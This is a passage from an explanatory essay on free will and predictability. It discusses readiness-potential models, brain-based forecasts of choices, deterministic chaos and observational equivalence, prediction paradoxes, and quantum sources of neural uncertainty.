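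Schurger and colleagues also tested a new prediction. If activity is always drifting towards and away from the threshold, people should respond faster to a signal that happens to come when activity is close to it. In 150 further trials, a click sometimes told the participants to press the button at once. As predicted, in the third of trials with the fastest responses, the voltage had already been more negative during the half-second before the click than in the slowest third. The participants could not have been preparing for a click they could not predict. The team excluded the 4% of trials in which participants said they had been about to move anyway. Fast responses also did not come later in the trials than slow ones, so growing impatience does not explain their speed.

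This evidence shows that random fluctuations could produce a readiness potential, but it doesn't show that they do, as Schurger and colleagues acknowledge. Later models are more realistic. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, used noise that is correlated over time, like the noise in real brain activity. In 2024, a simulated network of spiking neurons produced slow increases in firing that began about two seconds before it reached the threshold. Its cells formed competing clusters, and slow synapses sustained each fluctuation. Cells in the network that later increased their firing together were already correlated before the increase began, and recordings from single cells in people's frontal cortex showed the same pattern. Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025), in *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to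 decision states*, report similar slow increases in a model of frontal and temporal areas of the cortex.

### Objections to the noise account

Bogler and colleagues point out that nobody has directly measured the fluctuations that are supposed to trigger the movement. Schurger and colleagues inferred them from waiting times and from a voltage averaged over many trials.

Bogler and colleagues also reran the 2012 model 10,000 times to measure each input's contribution. By the time the total reached the threshold, the constant push had added 0.7 units on average, while the noise had added about zero. In slow runs, the noise had mostly held the total back. More than half of the runs crossed the threshold in the first five seconds, while the push was still raising the average. Some summaries are therefore misleading when they describe such movements as driven only by noise. In the model, people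 move within a reasonable time because of the push, and the noise explains why they move at one moment rather than another.

The linear ballistic accumulator, a model with no noise during the wait, fits the data about as well. The program draws a starting point and a speed at random at the beginning of each trial, and the total then climbs in a straight line. Bogler and colleagues simulated a version with a threshold of 6,000, so a total that starts at 2,000 and climbs by one unit per step reaches the threshold after exactly 4,000 steps. This model also produces a realistic spread of waiting times and something like a readiness potential. It accounts for the experiment with clicks too, because a total that has climbed further is closer to the threshold.

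If the ballistic model is right, an observer who could read the total twice early in the trial could calculate when the person will move, but under Schurger's model the observer would still have to guess what the noise will do. Bogler and colleagues think that a study of impatient rats, which other researchers have cited in support of Schurger's model, fits an early decision better. Most of the activity that predicted how long a rat would wait occurred around the start of the trial or before it.

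*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared actions that people timed themselves with the same actions done on instruction. Participants waited for a target to appear. In some trials they could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in others they skipped it when told to. EEG recordings became more alike from trial to trial before self-timed skips, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. But an accumulator also produces some convergence, because every run ends at the same threshold, so this result does not rule out a role for noise. *Probing for intentions* (2025) still describes the meaning of the readiness potential as contested.

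### Forecasting what people will do

Forecasting a choice means predicting it in individual trials. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reports an attempt to do this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by a few seconds. About a dozen volunteers watched a stream of letters and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A computer program learned which patterns of brain activity preceded each choice.

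Patterns of activity in two regions, one at the very front of the brain and the other in the parietal cortex towards the back, predicted the choice seven seconds before the volunteers reported making it. Because the fMRI signal lags behind brain activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the activity occurred up to ten seconds before the decision. The predictions were about 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The program could also predict when people would press, up to five seconds ahead, using other regions that are involved in preparing movements.

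Soon and colleagues think that the brain was preparing the decision unconsciously. Their results also fit a much weaker interpretation, in which the volunteers began with a slight leaning that later events often reversed. In the accumulation model without drift, a total a fifth of the way to one bound would be enough to predict the choice correctly six times out of ten. It is odd to call such a slight leaning a decision when the person does the opposite four times out of ten.

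Such experiments rely on people to report when they decided. Jesse Bengson and colleagues avoided this in *Spontaneous Neural Fluctuations Predict Decisions* (2014) by controlling the time of the decision. Nineteen volunteers looked at the centre of a screen and, when a cue appeared, chose whether to attend to the left or the right side. The gap between trials varied from two to eight seconds, so they could not tell when the next cue would come. The strength of the alpha waves at the back of their heads just before the cue predicted which side they would choose. The volunteers were probably not timing their preparation to the cue, though they could still have settled on a side well before it appeared.

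Electrodes inside the brain give a more detailed picture. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded 1,019 neurons or small groups of neurons in 12 people with epilepsy while they did Libet's task. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to find the source of the patients' seizures. Using the activity of 256 of these neurons or groups in a motor area, a program could detect with more than 80% accuracy that a decision to move was coming, 700 milliseconds before the time at which the patients said they made it.

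A detector that can tell the run-up to a decision from an earlier period 80% of the time would still raise many false alarms as a live forecaster. Suppose it checks a patient's brain every half-second, the patient moves about every six seconds, and the detector is right 80% of the time whether or not a movement is coming. Of every 12 checks, one comes just before a decision and 11 do not, so the detector raises on average 0.8 correct alarms and 2.2 false ones. Only about 27% of its alarms are right. Fried and colleagues did estimate the time of the decision to within a few hundred milliseconds, so combining successive readings helps. But Schurger and colleagues expect false alarms to limit any device that tries to detect intentions from slow fluctuations, because activity often approaches the threshold and falls back.

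### Accuracy and its limits

| Source | What researchers predicted | How far ahead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues | Left or right button | Up to 10 seconds before the reported decision | About 60% |
| Rolls (simulation) | Which group of cells would win | Before the options appeared | More than 68% |
| Fried and colleagues | Whether a decision to move was coming | 0.7 seconds before the reported decision | More than 80% |

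These figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers predicted different things by different methods. But brain activity becomes more informative as a decision approaches. In Fried and colleagues' recordings from the frontal cortex, 55 of 760 units had changed their firing rate one second before the reported decision, and 128 changed theirs in the last 400 milliseconds.

Forecasts made seconds ahead presumably depend on something that changes slowly, such as a mood, an intention or a lasting pattern of activity across a region, rather than on individual spikes. That would explain how they can succeed even though Nolte and colleagues' simulated cortex lost all trace of its exact starting voltages in less than half a second.

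An accuracy of 60% is also further from certainty than it sounds. Specifying left or right takes one bit of information. A forecast that is right 60% of the time provides about 0.03 bits, and one that is right 80% of the time provides about 0.28.

The double-pass experiments set a limit on how accurately anyone who knows only the situation can predict a decision. For the Dutch speakers who judged strings of letters, that limit was between 83% and 91%. Soon and colleagues' volunteers chose each button equally often, in runs that looked random, so someone who knew only the task could do no better than 50%. Brain scans raised the accuracy to 60%, because they picked up some of what differed between trials.

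Inconsistency between repeats therefore does not limit how well an observer who can look inside the brain can predict a decision. The limit for that observer depends on how much noise arises between the measurement and the decision, and these experiments cannot separate such noise from the shortcomings of the instruments. Each point in an fMRI image combines the activity of many thousands of cells, and Fried and colleagues recorded only a tiny sample of the cells in each patient's brain. The comparison with the Dutch speakers also shows that predictability depends heavily on the decision. When the evidence strongly favours one answer, a person's choice can be easier to predict without a scanner than a balanced choice is with one.

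### Partial prediction and determinism

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these experiments. In UC Davis' *Does 'free will' stem from brain noise?*, Bengson states that the state of the brain just before the cue "determines" which way a person will attend, but he also suggests that brain noise allows people to be "freed from simple cause and effect". The experiment showed only that earlier brain activity makes one choice more likely than the other, which supports neither statement.

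The successful forecasts are compatible with indeterminism, because the possible outcomes of an undetermined event can be unequally likely. If each choice were the toss of a loaded coin that lands heads 60% of the time, an observer who knew this could guess heads every time and be right about 60% of the time, even if nothing determined the result of any toss.

Failures to predict decisions are equally compatible with determinism, because they could come from causes that the instruments missed. The output of a random number generator, for example, can be fully determined by its seed but look random to someone who doesn't know the seed. In *Where's the Noise?*, Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues (2015) built a network with no randomness that reproduces important features of variable brain activity. Rolls calls brain function "to some extent non-deterministic", but he defines this by the random-looking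 timing of spikes, which a deterministic brain could also produce.

Even perfect prediction would not establish determinism. Suppose the ballistic model is correct and an undetermined event in the brain sets the starting point and speed at the beginning of each trial. An observer who measured them immediately afterwards could predict the time of every movement, even though nothing before the trial had determined it.

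## Does unpredictability show that the future is open?

Neither perfect prediction nor perfect unpredictability would settle whether determinism is true. Suppose neuroscientists measured a brain as well as anyone could and still had to guess what it would do next. Its behavior could still have been settled in advance, because even a rule short enough to carry out on a pocket calculator can produce results that are just as hard to predict while allowing only one future.

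### Coin tosses from a fixed rule

Take a number between 0 and 1. Double it and, if the result is 1 or more, subtract 1. Then do the same to the new number, and so on. Mathematicians write this rule as

T(x) = 2x mod 1

and call it the doubling map. It leaves nothing to chance, since every number has exactly one successor. Now suppose that an observer can't see the number, only whether it lies in the left half of the range (below 0.5) or the right half. Starting from the decimal part of pi, the numbers are 0.142, 0.283, 0.566, 0.133, 0.265, 0.531, 0.062 and 0.124. The observer's record reads left, left, right, left, left, right, left, left.

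This record is the starting number written in binary. The first binary digit after the point is 0 if a number is below a half and 1 otherwise. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and subtracting 1 removes any 1 that has crossed the point. The observer therefore reads off the digits of the starting number one by one. In this example, they are the digits of pi that Khrennikov presented as a passable record of coin tosses.

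Nearly every other starting number would work as well. Suppose the start is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The record "left, right, right" comes from starting numbers between 0.375 and 0.5, which make up an eighth of the range, and each of the other seven possible three-step records also comes from an eighth. Every record of n steps has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, the same as any particular sequence of n tosses of a fair coin. Knowing the record so far does not help predict the next step, because half of the starting numbers that fit it lead to the left and half to the right. The exceptions include 1/3, which produces a record that alternates forever, and all other fractions, which eventually produce a repeating pattern. But a number picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

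Better instruments would help the observer only for a while. Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, considers an observer who can tell which of 2ⁿ equal cells the number is in, and who therefore knows its first n binary digits and can predict the next n − 1 steps. That is nine steps with 1,024 cells and 19 with about a million. The error doubles at each step, which is the growth law of chaos again.

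An observer who sees only left and right would make the same forecasts for the doubling map as for a fair coin. But the map's starting number already contains the whole record, whereas each toss of an undetermined coin adds something new. Nolland points out that neither model explains why this record occurred rather than another, since even the deterministic one must take its starting number as given.

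### Two models for the same observations

Other deterministic systems behave like the doubling map in this respect. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, calls a deterministic and a stochastic model observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every sequence of observations. The deterministic model's probabilities come from a probability distribution over possible starting states, and observers see each state only to limited precision.

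Any stochastic process has a deterministic equivalent that is easy to construct. Its "state" is a complete list of all past and future outcomes, and its law of nature is to move one place along the list. Werndl calls this a cheat, because the list already contains the answers. More surprisingly, deterministic models from working science can also behave like chance processes. Werndl's examples include balls that bounce off convex obstacles, some systems of colliding spheres, and simplified models of the weather. Each produces the statistics of independent throws of a die when observed coarsely in the right way.

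Mathematicians once expected to tell deterministic and indeterministic models apart. According to Werndl's *Determinism and Indeterminism*, Andrei Kolmogorov tried to do so by measuring how much new information a process produces over time. The attempt failed because many deterministic systems, including some that obey Newton's laws, produce information steadily, as coin tosses do. The doubling map, for instance, gives the observer one new bit per step, the same as a fair coin.

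Werndl illustrates the problem with a toy model of the temperature in London, in which a temperature of m degrees today leads to 4m(1 − m/30) degrees tomorrow. From 10 degrees, the model gives 26.7, 11.9, 28.7 and 5.1 on the following days. A meteorologist might record only which of eight bands the temperature falls in. A stochastic model in which each band leads to one of two bands, with a probability of one half each, would then fit the record exactly as well as the deterministic model. If the meteorologist recorded only whether the temperature was above or below 15 degrees, a coin toss for each day would fit the record equally well.

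A deterministic system can still fit a stochastic model when it is observed more finely. Suppose the observer of the doubling map can distinguish eight cells. A number between 0.125 and 0.25 always moves to one of the two cells between 0.25 and 0.5, with equal probability. The record no longer looks like independent coin tosses, because the present cell rules out six of the eight cells for the next step. But it fits a Markov model, a stochastic model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Werndl proves that for many deterministic systems and any chosen precision, there is a Markov model that matches the system to that precision, although a higher precision requires a new model. Independent tosses cannot match these systems at every precision.

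Werndl also shows that the deterministic system doesn't have to be chaotic. A pointer that turns by the same irrational fraction of a circle at every step never returns to exactly the same place. Small errors in its position do not grow, but an observer who sees only which half of the dial it is in still cannot always tell which half comes next. This is a weaker example than the doubling map, because the observer could work out the pointer's position from a long enough record and then predict its movement.

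### What this means for recordings of nerve cells

Recordings of spikes and ion channels leave out most of a cell's physical state. If a stochastic model fits such data well, a deterministic model with unrecorded details may fit equally well, and vice versa. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2013) constructs equivalent deterministic and stochastic models for systems that change continuously, as a cell's voltage does.

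Unrecorded details can also make a process appear to have memory. In Nolland's example, an observer of the doubling map records whether the number is in the first third of the range (A) or the remaining two thirds (B). If the current entry is B, the probability that the next is A is 1/2 if the previous entry was A, but only 1/6 if it was B. The rule itself has no memory, but the previous entry helps show where in B the number lies. A number that has just come from A is always in the middle third, while one that has come from B is more likely to be in the last third, from which the next entry is never A. Similarly, when a cell's chance of firing depends on its earlier spikes, chance events in the cell may have lasting effects, or the cell may have an unrecorded state that changes by a fixed rule.

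A better test for randomness would not show whether the future is open. Khrennikov explains that mathematicians have defined a universal test that a sequence passes only if it is random, but that no algorithm can check whether a given sequence passes it. Even if we could certify that a spike train had no pattern, it might have come from a deterministic process, since the doubling map is deterministic and produces a patternless record from nearly every starting number.

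### What could favour one model

Philosophers disagree about how to choose between equivalent models, and Werndl discusses two earlier views. Patrick Suppes considered the deterministic and the stochastic description of a chaotic system equally good. John Winnie preferred the deterministic one, because finer observation might someday refute any particular stochastic model but would not refute the deterministic one.

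Werndl rejects both views. If a process is stochastic on a scale too small to observe, then the stochastic description is better, even though the data do not show that the process is stochastic. If nobody knows whether it is, the choice depends on other knowledge, above all fundamental physics. Werndl adds in a later chapter that the observations possible today cannot distinguish the two models, but that increasingly fine observations would if there were no limit to precision.

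Evidence about other systems can also help. *On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models* argues that a deterministic model based on Newton's laws can gain support from the success of other Newtonian models that make similar assumptions. For example, an astronomer with only a few rough sightings of a new comet is right to prefer a Newtonian orbit to a random path that fits them equally well, because Newton's laws have worked for so many other comets. For the brain, evidence of this kind would have to come from the physics of molecules and ions rather than the statistics of spikes.

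Nolland draws a more radical conclusion. If a deterministic and an indeterministic model agree on everything anyone has observed, then scientists have good reason to believe only in what the models share, such as the probabilities of different histories. Determinism and indeterminism might then be features of how we represent the world and not of the world itself. This is a reasonable warning against reading too much into a successful model, but the argument is about what the evidence supports, and Nolland allows that there may be a fact about whether the world is deterministic.

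### Options in a deterministic world

Some philosophers think that both kinds of description can be true of the same person. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, Christian List agrees with libertarians that free will requires more than one course of action to be open to a person, but argues that this can be so even if physics is deterministic.

The doubling map shows how this could work. Suppose the exact number represents the complete physical state of a person and their surroundings, and the half it lies in represents the person's psychological state: their beliefs, wishes and intentions. Many physical states go with the same psychological state, just as many numbers lie in the left half. The number after 0.2 must be 0.4, which is on the left, while the number after 0.3 must be 0.6, which is on the right. Histories described only by halves therefore branch, because "left" can be followed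 by either left or right, even though each exact number has only one possible future. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, criticises List's position but accepts that such a system is possible.

List also has to show that the coarser description is the right one to use when we ask what a person can do, and argues that nobody can explain human behaviour without it. Suppose one taxi driver takes List to Victoria Station and another takes List to King's Cross the next day. A complete account of the molecules in the drivers' brains would hardly reveal what the two events have in common, but we can easily explain both by saying that the driver understood the request and intended to fulfil it. Psychology and economics likewise treat people as choosing between options. List thinks we should accept as real whatever our best theories of a subject need. Like these options, unemployment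 does not appear in quantum mechanics, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody is unemployed.

One objection is that this kind of openness comes only from leaving out details. The description "a playing card lying face down" fits 52 different cards, but the card on the table is already the queen of hearts or it isn't. List could reply that we are only ignorant of which card it is, whereas complete knowledge of a person's psychology would still leave several actions possible. That difference is real, but it doesn't answer the objection. When the number is 0.3, the record could go left only in the sense that some other number in the left half would go left. Similarly, on List's account, a person who confesses could have kept silent if a slightly different brain state would have amounted to the same state of mind and led to silence. But van Inwagen's replay of history restores every detail,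 so a deterministic world would produce the confession every time.

Wright makes two further objections. The first is that theories of choice mention options to explain what people do, not to justify praising or blaming them, so the success of these theories does not show that having options in List's sense is enough for moral responsibility. The second is that microscopic facts about a person's body can limit what the person is able to do in the ordinary sense. If so, we can't ignore physics when we ask what someone could have done.

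The main issue is which facts to hold fixed when asking that question, and neural noise has no bearing on it. The branching List describes could occur in a brain without any noise, as long as different brain states that correspond to the same state of mind can lead to different actions.

### Forecasts that people hear about

Some limits on prediction would remain even for a predictor that knew every detail. Imagine a lamp with a circuit that reads a forecast of whether the lamp will be on or off in a minute, then switches the lamp to the opposite state. Any forecast given to the lamp will be wrong, however much the forecaster knows.

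Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. *The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael, 2016) describes a human version, in which someone who claims to know all the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe tells a person what they are about to do. The person has a policy of doing the opposite, and most people would say that nothing prevents them from following it. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its forecast to a device like the lamp. Determinism seems to imply that the intelligence could predict everything, but the device would be easy to build.

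The contradiction disappears once we state all the conditions. The intelligence cannot predict the lamp correctly if the lamp receives the prediction and works properly. This follows from logic alone, so it holds whether or not the world is deterministic. The lamp is still deterministic, and another observer who watches both the intelligence and the lamp and says nothing could correctly predict that the intelligence will announce "on" and that the lamp will go off.

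A forecast can be disclosed and still come true. Suppose 900 drivers would use a road if no traffic were forecast, and every two cars in the forecast deter one driver. A published forecast of 600 cars then deters 300 drivers, which leaves the 600 that were forecast. A disclosed forecast of the lamp is always wrong because the lamp has only two states and always ends up in the one that wasn't forecast.

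The brain scientist Donald MacKay applied the problem to human choices in the 1960s. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) agrees with MacKay that a forecast of someone's choice is a strange kind of knowledge, because it can become false when the person learns it, but he doesn't think much follows from this. Suppose Alice writes down what Bob will do, seals the note in an envelope and lets Bob open it after he has acted. If she is right every time, Bob will probably be as disturbed as if she had told him in advance. The paradox therefore applies only when people learn the forecast before they act, which the volunteers in the brain-scanner experiments did not.

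### Processes without a shortcut

A secret forecast still has to be finished before the event it predicts. This is easy for some processes. Someone who knows the exact starting number of the doubling map can multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and drop everything before the decimal point to find the number after a thousand steps, without working out the 999 numbers in between.

Other processes seem to offer no such shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it or simulate it step by step. One of his examples is a long row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour if the cell itself and its right-hand neighbour are both white. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's colour. If the row starts with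 a single black cell, that cell's first eight colours are black, black, white, black, black, black, white and white, and the sequence continues without any obvious pattern.

Wolfram suggests that brains are irreducible too, and that this is why people seem free even though they follow definite laws. In *Determinism in brains*, a note to the book's discussion of free will, he adds that nerve pulses once looked largely random, but that better measurements have provided growing evidence of precise deterministic rules. Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment is a good example of such evidence, because a cell's spikes lined up when they repeated the same fluctuating current. The result shows that a rule accounts for more of the cell's behaviour than it first appeared to, but not that it accounts for all of it.

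Irreducibility does not make the future open, since the row of cells has only one possible future. It also prevents prediction only when the predictor is no faster than the process. A computer that simulates a process at twice its natural speed can compute a day of it in twelve hours. Aaronson notes that a predictor would need only a little more computing power than the person it predicts. In the theory of computation, if a program takes n² steps, a general-purpose program can simulate it in about n^2.0001 steps.

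A process can also be irreducible in its details but easy to predict in outline. Nobody can work out the position of every molecule in a cup of tea without simulating each step, but it is easy to predict that the tea will be cold by evening. Even if every spike in a person's brain were irreducible, it might be easy to predict that the person will prefer tea to vinegar.

### States that nobody can copy

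Even a fast simulation can predict a brain only if it starts from the right state. Aaronson asks whether an outside observer, with any technology that the laws of physics allow, could learn enough about a brain, without destroying it, to predict what the person will do. The observer must give accurate probabilities for every possible action, but does not have to name the exact one. Classical physics sets no limit in principle on how much the observer could learn, but quantum mechanics does, because measuring a quantum object generally disturbs it.

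In simplified form, two numbers, a and b, describe the state of the simplest quantum object. Measuring the object gives either 0, with probability a², or 1, with probability b², and leaves it in a new state, so a single measurement reveals very little about a and b. An observer could work out both probabilities by measuring thousands of copies of the object, but quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown state.

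The proof, known as the no-cloning theorem, is short. Suppose a machine can copy an object that is definitely 0, which gives the pair 00, and an object that is definitely 1, which gives 11. In quantum mechanics, what happens to a combination of states is the same combination of what happens to each. The machine must therefore turn the state a·0 + b·1 into

a·00 + b·11

But two genuine copies would be in the state

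(a·0 + b·1)(a·0 + b·1) = a²·00 + ab·01 + ab·10 + b²·11

The two are the same only if a or b is zero. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, measurements on two genuine copies would disagree half the time, while measurements on the machine's pair would always agree.

If what people do depends on states like these, nobody could copy a brain exactly, and reading it closely enough to predict it might change it. Nobody knows whether behavior does depend on them, but Aaronson describes how it might. A single photon with slightly more energy could alter the paths of a few molecules near an ion channel, which could open the channel and make the cell fire, and other cells could then fire too. It is unclear whether this would take seconds, hours or days. Nolte and colleagues' simulated cortex diverged completely after a disturbance of about 600 ions per cell, which suggests that the later stages could be fast,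 but that is a much larger disturbance than a single photon. The photon might also leave traces elsewhere, which an observer could read without touching the brain.

In *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology*, Wiseman and Eisert (2007) are more confident that the limit applies to brains. The two physicists are sceptical about most proposed roles for quantum mechanics in life, but they argue that a brain is probably chaotic and so would amplify the quantum uncertainty about its particles until that uncertainty affected behaviour. No amount of study or technology would then let someone predict exactly how their neighbour would respond to a ball kicked into the yard at some sufficiently distant time.

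They do not conclude from this that the brain is indeterministic. Wiseman points to Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every particle always has a definite position. These positions help determine everything that happens later, but no observer can learn them more precisely than ordinary quantum mechanics allows. Measuring the exact positions of all the particles in a brain would instantly destroy it. If this interpretation is correct, human behaviour is fully determined, but no physical observer could predict it with certainty. Laplace's intelligence could, because it knows the positions without measuring them. This is the clearest case of a brain that would be unpredictable in principle even though only one future is possible.

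### Uncertainty without probabilities

Aaronson distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. We do not know whether the Dow Jones share index will end in an even digit three weeks from now, but almost everyone would agree that the probability is about a half. We also do not know whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation in the next 500 years, and there is no agreed way to assign a probability to that. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s.

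The difference matters in practice. Suppose a program has a fault that appears only when its random number generator produces 3456. The programmer can calculate how rarely this will happen and may decide to ignore the fault. If the fault appears when a user types 3456, the programmer can't do this, because some user may need that number.

Some statisticians deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argue that everyone has a probability for everything, which we can discover from the bets they accept. Aaronson replies that a reasonable person may refuse to take either side of a bet. Even if everyone did have such probabilities, two reasonable people could start from different ones, and nothing would make either set correct.

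The decay of a radium atom is uncertain only in the first way. Aaronson considers such an atom as mechanical as a clock, and asks whether anything in a brain could be uncertain in the second way, even for an observer with unlimited technology. He finds only one possible source in known physics, the initial state of the universe, which no known law fixes or gives probabilities for. A small piece of that state might have survived until now without leaving a readable trace on anything larger. Aaronson calls such a piece a freebit. If a freebit reached a brain and the brain amplified its effect, nobody could give even accurate probabilities for what the person would do.

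To count as a freebit, a state must have no cause anywhere in its past that an observer could measure and use to predict it. Suppose that the light in a laboratory varies inexplicably until someone traces it to a laser next door whose settings drift. Even if a freebit caused the drift, the state of the light wouldn't qualify, because an observer could predict it by measuring the laser. One candidate for a freebit is the faint radiation left over from the early universe, which constantly reaches the Earth. But this radiation dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so a freebit would have had to survive the hot period before that. It would also be odd if people lost their freedom by going down a deep mine, where the radiation can't reach them.

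Aaronson remains sceptical of the idea and says that evidence could refute it. It would fail if physicists could trace every quantum state that reaches a brain to some measurable cause, or if brains proved as predictable as a computer with a random number generator. Nobody has found a freebit, so the proposal shows at most that such deep unpredictability is conceivable.

In *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will*, Kalai (2022) argues for a similar kind of unpredictability on different grounds. He claims that nobody can ever reduce the noise in quantum devices enough to build a working quantum computer, and that for related reasons nobody can give even probabilities for the future of complex quantum systems, including people. His premise about noise looks doubtful, because in 2024 Google researchers reported a quantum memory whose errors became rarer as they made it larger. Kalai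 also acknowledges that there is "still a great distance" between showing that a system is unpredictable and showing that it has several possible futures.

Freebits would not show that the future is open either. In Aaronson's picture, the laws and the microscopic details of the early universe still determine what happens, apart from the ordinary chances of quantum measurement. Aaronson doubts that determinism matters if nobody could use it to predict anything. If the present state of the world doesn't seem to fix the future, a determinist can always add hidden facts to that state until it does. A believer could equally say that everything is written in an encyclopedia that only God can read. No observation could refute either claim, so Aaronson sees neither as a threat to free will.

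The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the opposite view. Determinism alarms people because physical necessity ties their actions to the distant past, whether or not any demon, or even God, actually predicts them. Aaronson is right that a form of determinism compatible with every possible observation explains nothing, but if it is true, only one future is possible.

The table shows which predictor each limit stops. It includes undetermined events for comparison because only they would prevent Laplace's intelligence from predicting the future even if it kept its forecasts secret.

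| Limit | Predictor it stops | Does it imply indeterminism? |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Any predictor with inexact data, beyond its prediction horizon | No |
| Coarse records | An observer who sees only the record | No |
| Disclosure | Any predictor, even Laplace's intelligence, that must reveal its forecast to someone or something that acts against it | No |
| Computational irreducibility | Any predictor that computes no faster than the process runs | No |
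| No-cloning theorem | Any physical observer who must leave the brain intact, if behaviour depends on its exact quantum state | No: Bohmian mechanics is deterministic and has the same limit |
| Freebits, if they exist | Any physical observer, even one who wants only probabilities | No |
| Undetermined events | Every predictor, including Laplace's intelligence | Yes |

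## Are the underlying physical events undetermined?

Laplace's intelligence could predict any brain it silently watched, unless some events in that brain were undetermined. The obvious candidates are the chance molecular collisions that open ion channels and make synapses fail. Physics gives good reason to think quantum uncertainty makes these collisions unpredictable. Whether they are also undetermined depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, which physicists still dispute.

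### From colliding molecules to a coin toss

On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, no particle has both an exact position and an exact momentum (its mass times its velocity). The more definite one is, the less definite the other must be. For a billiard ball this indefiniteness is very small, but collisions magnify it. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) calculated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty dominates in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*.

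Imagine one ball flying towards another. How they bounce depends on how far off-centre the hit is, and quantum mechanics makes this distance uncertain by some amount u. Making the ball's sideways position more definite does not get rid of the uncertainty, because its sideways speed then becomes less definite and it may drift further off course during the flight. The best compromise leaves

u = 2√(ħl/(mv))

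where l is the average distance between collisions, m is the ball's mass, v is its speed and ħ is a constant of nature, about 10⁻³⁴ in standard units. Since balls are round, a slightly different hit sends them off in noticeably different directions. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, where r is the ball's radius. The uncertainty is as large as the radius after

n = ln(r/u)/ln(1 + 2l/r)

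collisions. By then, it is not even definite which ball will take part in the next collision.

| System | Starting uncertainty, as a multiple of the radius | Growth at each collision | Collisions until quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiard balls | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 70 times | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 times | 25 |
| Water at body temperature | 0.4 | 4.6 times | 0.6 |
| Air | 18 | 4,000 times | −0.3 |

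A result below 1 means the formula does not apply, because quantum uncertainty is large from the start. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all randomness in water and air is quantum.

The model treats water as a gas of hard balls that fly freely between collisions, while real water molecules constantly attract and jostle their neighbours. It also uses classical physics to calculate how the uncertainty spreads, which Albrecht and Phillips say makes the estimate more conservative. But the conclusion does not depend on exact figures. If the starting uncertainty in water were ten times smaller, quantum uncertainty would still dominate after about two collisions, or a few trillionths of a second.

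They then follow the uncertainty through to a coin toss. Collisions with water molecules jostle the proteins that form ion channels, and the resulting channel noise makes the timing of nerve signals uncertain by about a millisecond. Suppose a hand moving upwards at 5 metres per second flicks a coin, adding another 5 metres per second. A flick that comes a millisecond early or late changes the coin's flight time by half a millisecond. The timing of the catch is just as uncertain, which brings the total to about 0.7 milliseconds. A coin one centimetre across, flicked at its edge, would spin about 640 times a second, so the uncertainty amounts to nearly half a turn, enough to change heads to tails.

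At that speed, the coin would rise about five metres, much higher than in a normal toss. For a coin 2.4 centimetres across that rises half a metre, the same formulas give an uncertainty of only about 6% of a turn, so the outcome would have to depend on other variation, such as how hard the person flicks. Albrecht and Phillips admit that they have probably neglected significant factors, and offer the calculation only as a plausibility argument. For the brain, the more important question is whether collisions in water make nerve signals uncertain, and that part of the argument does not depend on the coin.

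They also make the much stronger claim, which the argument about neurons does not need, that every successful use of probability in the physical world has a quantum origin. They say that a single counterexample would refute this claim. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of pi, which no quantum event can change. They reply that the bet is fair only if people choose which digit to bet on without regard to its value, and that noisy neurons or a roulette wheel ensure that they do. But if any human choice counts as a quantum source of randomness, it is hard to see what could count as a counterexample.

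Donald's *Neural Unpredictability, The Interpretation Of Quantum Theory, And The Mind-Body Problem* applies similar reasoning to synapses. A human brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ of them, and each receives a few spikes a second. If the outcome at every synapse is uncertain, at least 10¹⁴ uncertain events happen in a brain every second. Donald attributes this uncertainty to molecular collisions, a claim that needs an argument. Georgiev's *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will* (2021) treats the roughly 35% chance that a spike releases a vesicle in the cortex as quantum indeterminism, and uses it to calculate how much free will the cortex has, in terabytes per second. But 35% is a measured frequency, which a deterministic process could also produce.

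### Quantum coherence in the brain

Unlike anything discussed so far, some theories of consciousness require the brain to be something like a quantum computer. According to quantum mechanics, an ion can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being on the left and being on the right. As long as the superposition is coherent, its parts can interfere with each other like waves, and quantum computers rely on this interference. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain relies on it too, and that quantum computations take place in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

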